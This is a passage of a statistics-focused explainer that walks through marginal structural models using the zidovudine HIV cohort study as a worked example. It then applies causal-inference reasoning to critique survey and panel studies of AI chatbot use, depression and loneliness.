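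Marginal structural models don't suit this problem because a man who has left the smelter has no chance of further exposure there, so positivity fails. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) warns against using them for such studies and recommends g-estimation instead. The paper demonstrates the models on an HIV drug.

### The zidovudine study

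The Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study enrolled 5,622 gay and bisexual men in four areas of the United States between 1984 and 1991, and asked them to return every six months for an examination and blood tests. Hernán and colleagues analysed 2,178 of them who had HIV but no AIDS-defining illness or antiretroviral treatment at the start of follow-up. Half the men were followed for more than 69 months. By the end, 1,296 had started zidovudine (also called AZT) and 750 had died.

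The number of CD4 immune cells in the blood, or CD4 count, made zidovudine's effect hard to estimate. Men with low counts were more likely to start the drug and more likely to die, and the drug also changed the count. The CD4 count was therefore a time-varying confounder that earlier treatment had affected.

The results are mortality rate ratios, meaning the death rate among men taking zidovudine divided by the rate among men not taking it. A ratio above 1 suggests harm.

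| Analysis | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 3.55 | 2.95 to 4.27 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.32 | 1.92 to 2.81 |
| Ordinary regression with updated health measurements | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.96 |

In the unadjusted comparison, zidovudine appears to more than triple the death rate. It still appears harmful after adjustment for age, blood counts and symptoms at the start, because two men with the same CD4 count in 1987 could have very different counts by 1990, and the man whose count had fallen was more likely to get the drug. In the marginal structural model, which also accounts for these later changes, the drug appears to have cut the death rate by about a quarter.

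The ordinary regression with updated measurements shows a much larger benefit, but Hernán and colleagues explain that its ratio of 0.4 has no causal meaning. They illustrate one reason with red blood cells. Zidovudine can cause anaemia, so a man on the drug may have few red cells because of it. A man with equally few red cells who never took the drug is more likely to have failing bone marrow, which also raises his risk of death. Comparing men with equal red cell counts can therefore make the drug look protective even if it does nothing, which is the collider problem from Ruth's graph.

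The marginal structural model itself is

$$\lambda_{\bar a}(t \mid V) = \lambda_0(t)\exp(\beta_1 a(t) + \beta_2 V)$$

Here $\lambda_{\bar a}(t \mid V)$ is the death rate that would occur in month $t$ if every man with starting characteristics $V$ had followed the treatment history $\bar a$. The baseline rate is $\lambda_0(t)$, and $a(t)$ is 1 for men on the drug and 0 for men off it. The causal rate ratio is $\exp(\beta_1)$. The researchers split the data into 143,194 person-months and fitted a weighted logistic regression for whether each man died in each month. This gives nearly the same answer as a survival model because the risk of death in any one month is small.

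### Stabilised weights

The worked example weighted each person by one over the probability of the treatment they had. Hernán and colleagues used stabilised weights instead, which put a second probability on top of the fraction:

$$sw(t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{P(A_k \mid \bar A_{k-1}, V)}{P(A_k \mid \bar A_{k-1}, \bar L_k)}$$

The weight is the product of one factor for each month $k$. Each factor's denominator is the probability of the man's actual treatment that month, given his earlier treatment and all his recorded health measurements so far, $\bar L_k$. The numerator is the same probability given only his earlier treatment and his baseline characteristics. The researchers assumed that nobody stopped taking zidovudine after starting, so every factor after the month a man started equals 1.

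An example with four hypothetical men shows what the numerator does. Given only their baseline characteristics, each man has a 2% chance of starting the drug in any month. Given their current health, the two men with steady CD4 counts have a 1% chance each month, and the two with falling counts have a 2% chance in the first month, 10% in the second and 20% in the third.

| CD4 count | Treatment | Plain weight | Stabilised weight |
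|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Started in month 3 | 5.67 | 0.11 |
| Falling | Not started | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Steady | Started in month 3 | 102.03 | 1.96 |
| Steady | Not started | 1.03 | 0.97 |

The man with a steady count who started the drug has a plain weight of 102, largely because few men start in any particular month, whatever their health. That rarity is unrelated to confounding, and the top of the fraction in the stabilised weight cancels it. The stabilised weight reflects how far a man's current health changed his chance of treatment. Men with falling counts get less weight if they started the drug and more if they didn't, so men who were getting sicker are no longer overrepresented in the treated group.

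The numerator can include baseline characteristics only because the marginal structural model also adjusts for them. Adding later CD4 counts to the numerator would bring back the original problem.

In the real data, the estimated probability of a man's own treatment history after 24 months ranged from 0.002 to 0.939. The plain weights therefore ranged from 1.06 to 500, while the stabilised weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67, with an average near 1. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) explains that both kinds of weight give unbiased estimates if the method's assumptions hold, but stabilised weights usually give more precise ones. The plain weights gave almost the same rate ratio as the stabilised weights, 0.76, but a wider interval of 0.54 to 1.05, which includes 1, or no effect.

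### Dropout and standard errors

Some men stopped attending, and the study ended while many others were still alive. Statisticians call both censoring. If men who were getting sicker dropped out more often, the men who remained would be unusually healthy. The researchers therefore gave each man a censoring weight, built in the same way from his probability of remaining in the study up to that month. The top of the fraction uses his treatment history and starting characteristics, and the bottom also uses his later health measurements. A man who stayed despite a health record that usually led to dropping out counts for more, because he stands in for similar men who left.

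The final weight is the treatment weight multiplied by the censoring weight. Dropout made little difference early on, because 95% of the men were still in the study at 24 months and the stabilised censoring weights ranged only from 0.93 to 1.23. The censoring weights correct for dropout only if the recorded measurements explain it. If men left because of an illness that nobody recorded, the bias would remain.

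Weighting also causes ordinary software to overestimate how much information the data contain, because it counts a man with a weight of 6 as six independent people. The researchers used robust standard errors, which account for the correlation between records from the same man. With plain weights, the ordinary interval was 0.71 to 0.80, while the robust interval was 0.54 to 1.05. Someone who relied on the ordinary interval would have been very confident of a benefit, even though the result was compatible with no benefit. The robust intervals are conservative, meaning that in large samples they contain the true value at least 95% of the time if the study's other assumptions hold.

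### Comparison with randomised trials

Randomised trials of zidovudine have had mixed results. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports a trial in 282 people who already had AIDS or a serious related illness. Nineteen people on placebo and one on zidovudine died during follow-up, which lasted at most 24 weeks.

The drug did much less for people who took it earlier. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (Drusano, Egorin and colleagues, 1992) studied 338 people with symptoms but without AIDS. Early treatment slowed progression to AIDS, but 23 people died in the early group and 20 in the late group. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) randomised 1,749 people without symptoms to take zidovudine immediately or wait until they became ill or, under a later rule, had persistently low CD4 counts. In the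 immediate group 96 people died, compared with 76 in the deferred group, a difference that chance could explain.

*Zidovudine, didanosine, and zalcitabine in the treatment of HIV infection* (HIV Trialists' Collaborative Group, 1999) pooled nine trials comparing immediate with deferred zidovudine in 7,722 participants without AIDS. Immediate treatment halved the rate of disease progression in the first year, but the advantage faded, and survival never differed between the groups. The rate ratio for death was 1.04, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.15.

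These trials make the unadjusted ratio of 3.6 very hard to believe, so the marginal structural model almost certainly moved the estimate in the right direction. But they don't confirm the model's estimate of 0.74, because the model compared continuous treatment with none, while the trials mostly compared immediate with deferred treatment. In the pooled trials, 61% of the deferred group eventually started antiretroviral drugs. If zidovudine helps mainly in advanced disease, as the 1987 trial suggests, taking it could be better than never taking it even though starting early is no better than waiting.

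Leftover confounding could also explain some of the gap, because Hernán and colleagues did not adjust for other drugs. Doctors in Concorde often prescribed drugs to prevent a type of pneumonia when CD4 counts were low. If men on zidovudine were more likely to get those drugs than untreated men with the same counts, zidovudine would have looked more effective than it was. Didanosine, another HIV drug, could have had the same effect. Adding it to zidovudine reduced the death rate by 28% in the pooled trials. It's hard to tell how much either affected the estimate.

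Researchers could also check ordinary regression directly in Concorde by comparing its results with those of the randomised groups. *Impact of treatment changes on the interpretation of the Concorde trial* (1997) reports that models using each person's latest CD4 count gave "seriously biased estimates" of the drug's effect. The researchers instead used a method that kept the randomised comparison and corrected for people changing treatment. This correction moved the ratio for death from 1.26 to 1.37, with an interval of 0.91 to 2.08, so it did not reveal a survival benefit.

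### From CD4 counts to mood

In a chatbot study, mood corresponds to the CD4 count and chatbot use to zidovudine. The raw comparison in the worked example made a helpful chatbot look harmful, just as the unadjusted ratio made zidovudine seem to raise the risk of death.

In the Concorde trial, people who took zidovudine immediately had CD4 counts about 30 cells per microlitre higher than the deferred group for at least three years, but they didn't live longer. A chatbot might similarly improve people's mood by Sunday without making them any less depressed six months later, so researchers who want to know about lasting depression have to measure it.

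The comparison with HIV is weakest on the reasons for treatment. Concorde's doctors decided when to prescribe mainly from symptoms, CD4 counts or both, and the cohort study recorded both. Even so, Hernán and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of no unmeasured confounding would never be exactly true. Chatbot users decide for themselves when to chat, often because of an argument, a sleepless night or an empty evening that researchers don't know about. Like the bad news in the worked example, many of these events will affect both chatting and later mood in ways that a mood score doesn't capture. Researchers can test how much their estimate would change if there were unrecorded causes of a given strength, but they can't rule those causes out.

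Frequent decisions about chatbot use can also make even stabilised weights unmanageable, because small daily differences multiply. A man in the zidovudine study could start the drug only once, so his treatment weight stopped changing afterwards. Someone can open a chatbot several times a day, and each decision adds a factor to the weight. Suppose a study records whether people chat on each of 30 days. If a model that includes current mood gives one person an 80% chance of doing what they did each day, and a model without it gives 70%, their stabilised weight is 0.875 to the power of 30, or about 0.02. If the two percentages are swapped, the weight is about 55.

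Measuring minutes of use instead doesn't avoid this problem. Robins and colleagues show that unstabilised weights are unusable when treatment is continuous. Stabilised weights can still work, but the researcher has to model the whole distribution of minutes correctly, including the few people who chat all day.

A chatbot study could copy the zidovudine design by recording only the week someone first starts chatting nightly, and counting them as a nightly user from then on. This would keep the weights much more stable. But plenty of people would stop after a few days, so the study would estimate the effect of starting nightly chatting, whether or not people continued.

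## AI use and depression in US surveys: an association and an emulated trial

Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, led two 2026 studies of AI use and depression that seem to disagree. In January, Perlis and colleagues reported that Americans who used AI daily had slightly more depressive symptoms than those who never used it. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, May 2026) found no significant effect of frequent use on later symptoms. The January paper compares people at a single point in time. The May paper uses target trial emulation, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would have liked to run and then imitate it with observational data.

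### The January survey

The 20,847 adults in the January paper each answered one survey between 20 April and 27 May 2025. They reported how often they used AI, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "multiple times a day", and filled in the PHQ-9. A little over half had never used AI, and about one in ten used it at least daily.

Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, household income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in an urban, suburban or rural area. After this adjustment, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it multiple times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). These differences are small on a scale that runs to 27. People who used AI multiple times a day weren't clearly worse off than those who used it once a day.

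The researchers then looked at who scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate depression. Daily users' odds of reaching it were 1.29 times everyone else's (1.15 to 1.46). Odds are the number of people who reach the threshold divided by the number who don't. Among people who used AI less than daily, 25.9% reached it. Multiplying their odds by 1.29 gives a probability of about 31%, which is roughly five more people in every hundred and a relative increase of less than 29%.

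Among daily users, 87% used AI for personal purposes and 48% for work, so at least a third did both. When the researchers added purpose to the regression, personal use was associated with a score 0.31 points higher (0.10 to 0.52), while work and school use had no significant association. This doesn't show that personal use is more harmful, because one association can be significant and another non-significant without the two differing significantly from each other. Low mood could also lead to personal use, since someone who feels low has more reason to ask a chatbot for personal advice than for help with work.

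Perlis and colleagues cautioned that depression could lead to AI use, or that neither might cause the other. They also couldn't exclude unmeasured confounders such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses. To test whether AI users were simply people who spend a lot of time online, they adjusted for social media use, and the association didn't change.

The survey also relied on people's own reports of their AI use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson points out that people with depression tend to overestimate how much they use technology. If two people used AI equally, the more depressed one would then tend to report heavier use.

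The January survey is therefore decent evidence that American adults who say they use AI daily are, on average, slightly more depressed than those who don't use it, but it provides very little evidence about why.

### Designing the trial first

Observational studies often go wrong because the researchers never settled exactly what they were comparing, or from what date. Chong, Sibley and Bulbulia (2026), in *How work hours affect well-being*, apply target trial emulation to a New Zealand survey and explain how it avoids this. Researchers first write down who could join the ideal trial, when follow-up would start, which strategies they would compare and what they would measure. They then work out how to imitate each part with the data they have. For the May study, the parts look like this:

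| Part of the design | Ideal trial | Emulation by Perlis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US adults | 19,099 adults who answered a baseline survey |
| Time zero | The day of random assignment | The baseline survey |
| Strategies | Use AI multiple times a week or more, or use it less or not at all | The frequency people reported at baseline (2,862 were frequent users) |
| Assignment | A coin toss | People chose for themselves, and the researchers weighted the data |
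| Outcome | PHQ-9 score at follow-up | The same, for the 3,109 people who returned |
| Estimand | Average difference between the two groups | The same, after weighting |

Time zero is when follow-up starts. In a trial, researchers confirm each person's eligibility, assign them to a group and start their follow-up at about the same time. An observational study can easily separate these steps by accident. Suppose researchers defined frequent users as people who kept up frequent use for six months. Anyone who felt worse and stopped in the second month would be missing from that group, so AI would look safer than it is. Perlis and colleagues avoided this mistake by classifying people by their answers at baseline.

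The surveys ran from 18 June 2024 to 8 January 2025. In the weighted analysis, PHQ-9 change differed by −0.18 points (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59), slightly in favour of frequent users. Other outcome definitions also gave no significant effect. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' view that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding".

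### Mood at the start

The weights have to substitute for random assignment. As in the worked example, they should make frequent and infrequent users alike on the characteristics the researchers recorded. The study's abstract doesn't name those characteristics, but the most important would be the baseline PHQ-9 score.

Using the change in score as the outcome doesn't remove the need to adjust for baseline mood. Suppose frequent users start 1 point worse than everyone else, and 30% of that gap comes from temporary low mood that has passed by the follow-up survey. Frequent users will then improve by 0.3 points relative to everyone else, even if AI has no effect. If AI use worsened mood by 0.3 points, the two effects would cancel out and the researchers would find no difference in the change between groups.

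Weighting on baseline PHQ-9 would largely fix this, but it could hide harm that happened before time zero. Many of the frequent users had probably been using AI for months before the survey. If AI had already raised their scores by 1 point and the scores then stayed there, the researchers would be comparing them with non-users who were equally depressed for other reasons, and would estimate an effect of zero.

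Trials usually avoid this by recruiting people who haven't started the treatment. Researchers with three surveys could do something similar. They could select people who rarely used AI in the first survey, then compare depression in the third between those who had taken it up by the second and those who hadn't. Chong and colleagues similarly spread their study over three years, adjusting for work hours and all 28 well-being outcomes in the first year, using work hours in the second as the exposure, and measuring the outcomes in the third.

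Another option is to change who is eligible. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, an emulated trial of diet, included extra analyses that excluded people who already had clinically relevant depressive symptoms or took antidepressants at time zero. The same restriction in an AI study would show more clearly whether frequent use precedes new depression. But it would leave out people who are already depressed, and they may be the most at risk.

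### Usage measured once

Perlis and colleagues classified people by their AI use at baseline, so they estimated the effect of being a frequent user at that point, regardless of later use. If baseline was in June, someone who used AI daily then but gave it up in July still counts as a frequent user, as someone who took it up in July still counts as an infrequent one. Randomised trials often make the same kind of comparison, called intention-to-treat, which keeps people in their assigned group even if they stop the treatment.

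Switching tends to pull such an estimate towards zero. Suppose frequent use raises PHQ-9 scores by 1 point for as long as it lasts. If 30% of the frequent users have stopped by follow-up and 20% of the others have started, then 70% of one group and 20% of the other are using AI frequently, and the groups differ by only 0.5 points. Switching was probably common, because AI use was spreading quickly. In the emulated trial, 15.0% of people used AI multiple times a week or more at baseline, compared with 19.1% in the spring 2025 survey.

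Treatment-confounder feedback after baseline doesn't bias the estimate of this effect, because any later use that early use causes is part of the total effect. But most people who worry about chatbots want to know what happens to someone who keeps using them heavily for months. Answering that question would require repeated measurements of use and mood, and a g-method.

Emulated trials can compare sustained strategies if the data allow it. *Physical activity across mid-life and mortality outcomes in Australian women* compares meeting exercise recommendations over 15 years with consistently not meeting them. A similar study of AI use could be shorter, but each person would have to report their usage more than once.

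### The people who didn't return

Only 16.3% of the baseline participants answered the follow-up survey. If frequent users responded at the same rate as everyone else, about 470 of the original 2,862 remained.

Dropout causes bias if it depends on both usage and later mood. Suppose frequent use makes one in five users 5 points worse and doesn't affect the rest, so the average harm is 1 point. If the people who got worse are half as likely to answer the second survey, they make up one in nine of the frequent users who return, and the average harm appears to be 0.56 points. Weights built from baseline answers can't correct for this, because these users got worse after baseline.

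A low return rate doesn't prove that the estimate is biased. People who answer internet surveys may skip the next one because they are busy or never saw the invitation. If that explains nearly all the dropout, the remaining 3,109 people are just a smaller sample. But the potential for bias is much greater when five in six people are missing. Chong and colleagues weighted for dropout even though they had outcome data for 62% of their participants.

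### Work, advice and companionship

The emulated trial put use for work, school and personal purposes into one category, and even personal use includes several kinds of use. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms* (Lee, 2026), a commentary on the January survey, divides personal use into practical help, advice on personal problems, and companionship. Lee predicts that companionship and emotionally validating use will be more strongly associated with depression than practical use, particularly when AI replaces human contact.

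*Beyond Frequency*, a study of university students in China, found no association between overall frequency of AI use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI to search for information had fewer symptoms, while those who used it for chat or companionship had more, which is consistent with the idea that a single measure of frequency can hide opposite patterns. The results fit Lee's prediction less well, because using AI for writing help or programming was also associated with more symptoms, with slightly larger coefficients than for companionship. All of these associations were very weak.

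The interval in the emulated trial also does not rule out serious harm to a minority. If a tenth of the frequent users were harmed and nobody else was affected, those people could be 5.9 points worse off on average, enough to move someone from mild to moderate depression, without raising the overall average above 0.59.

Perlis and colleagues looked for such differences with causal forests, a machine learning method that uses many decision trees to find groups of people for whom the effect differs. They found no significant evidence of any (p = 0.81). However, a causal forest can sort people only by characteristics the researchers supply, and a subgroup made up of a tenth of the 470 frequent users would contain only 47 people. The researchers say they can't rule out harm to vulnerable individuals.

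### Reading the two results together

If the study's assumptions hold, an average harm of more than about 0.6 points is unlikely given the interval. Both January differences were larger than that. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap between 1.08 and −0.18. If both studies had estimated the same quantity in separate samples, sampling error would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time.

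But the two studies estimated different quantities. The January figure compares people who used AI every day with people who never used it. The emulated trial compares people who used it at least multiple times a week with everyone else, including weekly users, so we would expect a smaller difference even if AI did some harm. The last survey in the emulated trial also ended more than three months before the other survey began. People may have been using different models by then, and using them for different things.

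The simplest explanation that fits both papers is that frequent AI use has little effect on the average person's depression, and that people who are already struggling use it somewhat more. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which found no significant effect on emotional state, is consistent with this. But the results of both papers would also fit if AI made people slightly more depressed when they first started using it and did no further harm.

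Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI use is "unlikely to cause increased depressive symptoms among most US adults". This goes further than their data, because an average near zero could also come from some people getting better while others get worse. The data show only that, among the adults who returned within seven months, those who were using AI multiple times a week at the start did not become noticeably more depressed, on average, than those who were using it less.

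## Panel studies of companionship chatbots and loneliness

The emulated trial classified people by their AI use at a single point in time. In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times, so they can see whether a change in chatbot use comes before or after a change in mood. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is a panel study by the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and her graduate student Dunigan Folk, who surveyed people four times over a year.

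Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Only 979 completed all four surveys, and another 466 completed three. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used them this way.

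Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the same four months, and with a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure | Loneliness predicted later chatbot use | Chatbot use predicted later loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

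In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatting wouldn't change it much. This is plausible, but a question about recent isolation also picks up short-lived troubles, which may lead people to use a chatbot. The isolation question is therefore the measure most likely to detect a real effect, but also the most exposed to time-varying confounding.

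### Cross-lagged panel models

Psychologists usually analyse two-way relationships like this one with a cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which such models made up more than 90% of those used for the purpose. If $L_t$ is loneliness at survey $t$ and $A_t$ is social chatbot use, the model has two equations:

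$$L_t = \alpha_L + \beta_L L_{t-1} + \gamma_L A_{t-1} + d_{L,t}$$

$$A_t = \alpha_A + \beta_A A_{t-1} + \gamma_A L_{t-1} + d_{A,t}$$

The $\alpha$ terms are constants, and the $\beta$ terms describe how far loneliness and chatbot use carry over from one survey to the next. The $d$ terms are the parts of current loneliness and chatbot use that the previous survey's measurements don't explain. Researchers care about the cross-lagged coefficients, $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_A$. Among people who were equally lonely at the previous survey, $\gamma_L$ is how much lonelier people are now for each extra unit of chatbot use at that survey. Among people who used chatbots equally at the previous survey, $\gamma_A$ is how much more they use them now for each extra unit of loneliness at that survey.

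A cross-lagged coefficient measures the effect of chatting in one period on loneliness in the next, not the cumulative effect of chatting all year. Suppose the cross-lagged coefficient $\gamma_L$ is 0.1, the carryover of loneliness from one period to the next $\beta_L$ is 0.5, and someone chats one unit more in each of three periods. The last period adds 0.1 to their final loneliness. The one before adds 0.05, because half of its effect has faded, and the first adds 0.025, for a total of 0.175.

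If the equations are right, this sum avoids the double bind of ordinary regression, because it includes the part of early chatting's effect that passes through later loneliness. Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*, explain that models of this type handle treatment-confounder feedback by describing the whole process. This works only if every part of the description is right. The equations above would be wrong if, say, chatting harmed only people who were already lonely.

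It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Mulder and colleagues compared the approach with marginal structural models on simulated data and found that the extra assumptions didn't always cause more bias, even when some of them were false. They also complain that researchers rarely state an estimand yet often describe cross-lagged coefficients in causal language, which seems to me the more serious problem for psychology.

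### What a random intercept adds

Some people are lonelier than others year after year, and the basic cross-lagged model doesn't fully adjust for these lasting differences. Suppose two people report the same loneliness in spring, but one uses a chatbot much more. If people who are usually lonelier also use chatbots more, the heavier user was probably less lonely than usual that spring. By summer she is back to her usual level of loneliness, and the model attributes the increase to her chatbot use.

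The resulting error can be large. Suppose that half the variation in loneliness and in chatbot use comes from stable differences between people, and the other half is random at each survey. Suppose the stable parts have a correlation of 0.6, and neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other. The model would still give standardised cross-lagged coefficients of about 0.16 in both directions, which would look like a feedback loop.

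The psychologist Ellen Hamaker and two colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits the score of person $i$ at survey $t$ into three parts:

$$L_{it} = \mu_t + I_i + L^*_{it}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average across everyone at that survey, $I_i$ is how far the person usually is from the average, and $L^*_{it}$ is what remains. The model splits chatbot use in the same way and applies the two cross-lagged equations only to the remainders. If Ruth usually scores 2 points above average for loneliness and this time scores 5 above, her remainder is 3. The coefficient $\gamma_L$ now describes whether people become lonelier than they usually are after chatting more than they usually do.

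This removes confounding by anything that shifts a person's scores by the same amount at every survey, such as lifelong shyness, even if nobody measured it. It doesn't remove confounding by things that change over time. It also needs at least three surveys, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out.

Money worries can last for months, keep people at home and make a free companion more appealing, so they can affect both loneliness and chatbot use. Suppose they explain 40% of the ups and downs in each, and their levels at neighbouring surveys have a correlation of 0.5. Even if researchers knew everyone's usual levels exactly, the equations would give false coefficients of about 0.14 in both directions. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* warns that shared states can cause this problem when they persist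 from one survey to the next.

Coefficients in real panel studies are often small. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* fitted a random-intercept model to four surveys of 1,923 older Dutch adults. More social internet use predicted slightly less loneliness later (a coefficient of −0.07), while loneliness didn't predict later use. A fairly weak shared cause could produce or hide a link of that size.

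The random-intercept model can also fail to converge, meaning that the software can't find a solution. This happened in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-survey study. In the simpler model, feeling supported by a chatbot at the second survey predicted less loneliness at the third, but it also predicted more anxiety about socialising, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

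Folk and Dunn recorded some life changes, including house moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, none of these predicted more chatbot use, although breakups predicted weaker social connection. A confounder has to affect both chatbot use and social connection, so breakups probably don't explain the findings, but illness, debt and quarrels still might.

The questions are worded so that each answer covers four months, which adds a timing problem. Someone whose close friend moves away shortly before the second survey might report slightly more chatbot use in that survey and much more isolation in the third. The chatbot use would then seem to predict the isolation.

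Still, there is other evidence that chatbots can increase loneliness. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI assistants for longer also reduced loneliness, but most participants had used them for practical purposes, so the experiment supports few conclusions about companionship.

### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them answered again about 12 months later. Both surveys measured well-being with six questions, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

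People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start did not have significantly lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being and later use. The direct link was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Results were similar for using chatbots for companionship and for disclosing personal matters to them.

The researchers did find a small indirect link through later use. They calculated it by multiplying two coefficients:

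$$0.42 \times (-0.08) \approx -0.03$$

The 0.42 means that intensive users tended to stay that way, which is hardly in doubt. The case for harm therefore depends on the −0.08, which links use at follow-up to well-being at follow-up. People who were using chatbots more at follow-up than their first survey would predict also felt worse than it would predict. The chatbot use may have made them feel worse, or a bad year may have led them to use chatbots more. The product of the two numbers would be −0.03 and statistically significant in either case.

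A second analysis looked at time spent with other people in person. Intensive users at follow-up spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect link of −0.02. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which chatbots take up time that people would otherwise spend with friends and family.

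But they measured in-person contact only at follow-up, so the data can't show whether anyone's contact fell. People may instead have felt low first, then seen less of their friends and filled the time with a chatbot. That sequence would produce the same three correlations, and adjusting for contact would still shrink the link between chatting and well-being.

The paper's abstract also overstates the role of contact by describing the links with well-being as "mainly explained" by lower in-person interaction. After adjustment for contact, the direct link between intensity and well-being was −0.06, three times the size of the indirect link, so contact accounted for only about a quarter of the total. The direct link was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show it was zero. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant.

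Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing problem with a simulation. They replaced use at follow-up with simulated values for some point during the year, which they made by combining each person's first and second answers. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. This could mean that recent chatting matters most, but we would also expect it if low well-being at follow-up had increased people's use.

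Dropout could also have biased the results, because intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this with a model of who came back, but they acknowledge that the adjustment can't remove bias from unrecorded causes of dropout. About 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment platform, so the researchers couldn't contact them.

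With a third survey, researchers could relate chatbot use at the first survey to contact at the second and well-being at the third, while adjusting for earlier values of all three.

### Replika users on Reddit and ChatGPT users in Japan

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts instead of using surveys. They identified 3,451 users of the companion chatbot Replika from phrases such as "my Replika", and collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

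The researchers matched people on their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If the share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among the others, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points. In the real data, the share of posts that a classifier flagged as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. The share flagged for suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more.

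Like a random intercept, this method removes fixed differences between people. It also removes the effect of events that change everyone's posts equally. It can't remove the effect of a bereavement or divorce that leads someone to try Replika and then makes them lonelier over the following year. Similar trends in the two groups beforehand wouldn't rule out this confounding, because the bereavement or divorce could happen just before the person joins the forum.

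The date each person started using Replika is also doubtful, since someone may use it for months before posting about it. If the later posts include those in Replika forums, where people often discuss loneliness, some of the increase may come from users writing about loneliness they already felt.

The survey evidence from Japan is less worrying. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and, through that loneliness, had lower well-being. These links did not hold over time. The paper suggests that the effects may be short-lived, but stable differences between people would produce the same pattern even if ChatGPT use had no effect.

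Of the seven kinds of use the study examined, only programming predicted a decline in well-being, and loneliness didn't explain the link. If none of the seven had any effect, independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result, so this finding needs replication before anyone builds a theory on it.

### Analysing four surveys with a g-method

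No study that applies a g-method to panel data on chatbots and loneliness has come to light. Four surveys like Folk and Dunn's would be enough to try it. One possible design is as follows:

| Part of the analysis | Choice |
|---|---|
| Baseline, $V$ | Loneliness, chatbot use, age, gender, country and life events at the first survey |
| Exposure, $A_2$ and $A_3$ | Any social chatbot use reported at the second and third surveys |
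| Time-varying confounders, $L_2$ | Isolation, social connection and life events at the second survey |
| Outcome, $Y$ | Emotional isolation at the fourth survey |
| Estimand | Average isolation if everyone used chatbots socially in both periods, minus the average if nobody did |

Isolation at the third survey is absent on purpose. It covers the same four months as $A_3$, so it may partly be a result of that use. The marginal structural model would be

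$$E[Y^{a_2,a_3} \mid V] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_2 + \beta_2 a_3 + \beta_3 V$$

and the estimand is $\beta_1 + \beta_2$. Because the model already adjusts for everything in $V$, only the second exposure needs a weight:

$$sw = \frac{P(A_3 \mid A_2, V)}{P(A_3 \mid A_2, V, L_2)}$$

Someone who felt very isolated at the second survey and kept using a chatbot might have had a 30% chance of doing so based on her earlier use and baseline answers, and a 45% chance once her recent isolation is included. Her weight would be 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. An equally isolated person with the same history who didn't use a chatbot would get 0.70/0.55, or 1.27.

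A second set of weights would adjust for dropout, as in the zidovudine study, but the sample might still be too small. If 28% of the 979 people who completed every survey were social users at the second one, and two-thirds of those still were at the third, only about 180 people would have been social users at both.

To use the parametric g-formula instead, researchers would model each part of $L_2$ from earlier use and baseline answers, model final isolation from the full history, and then simulate the two plans.

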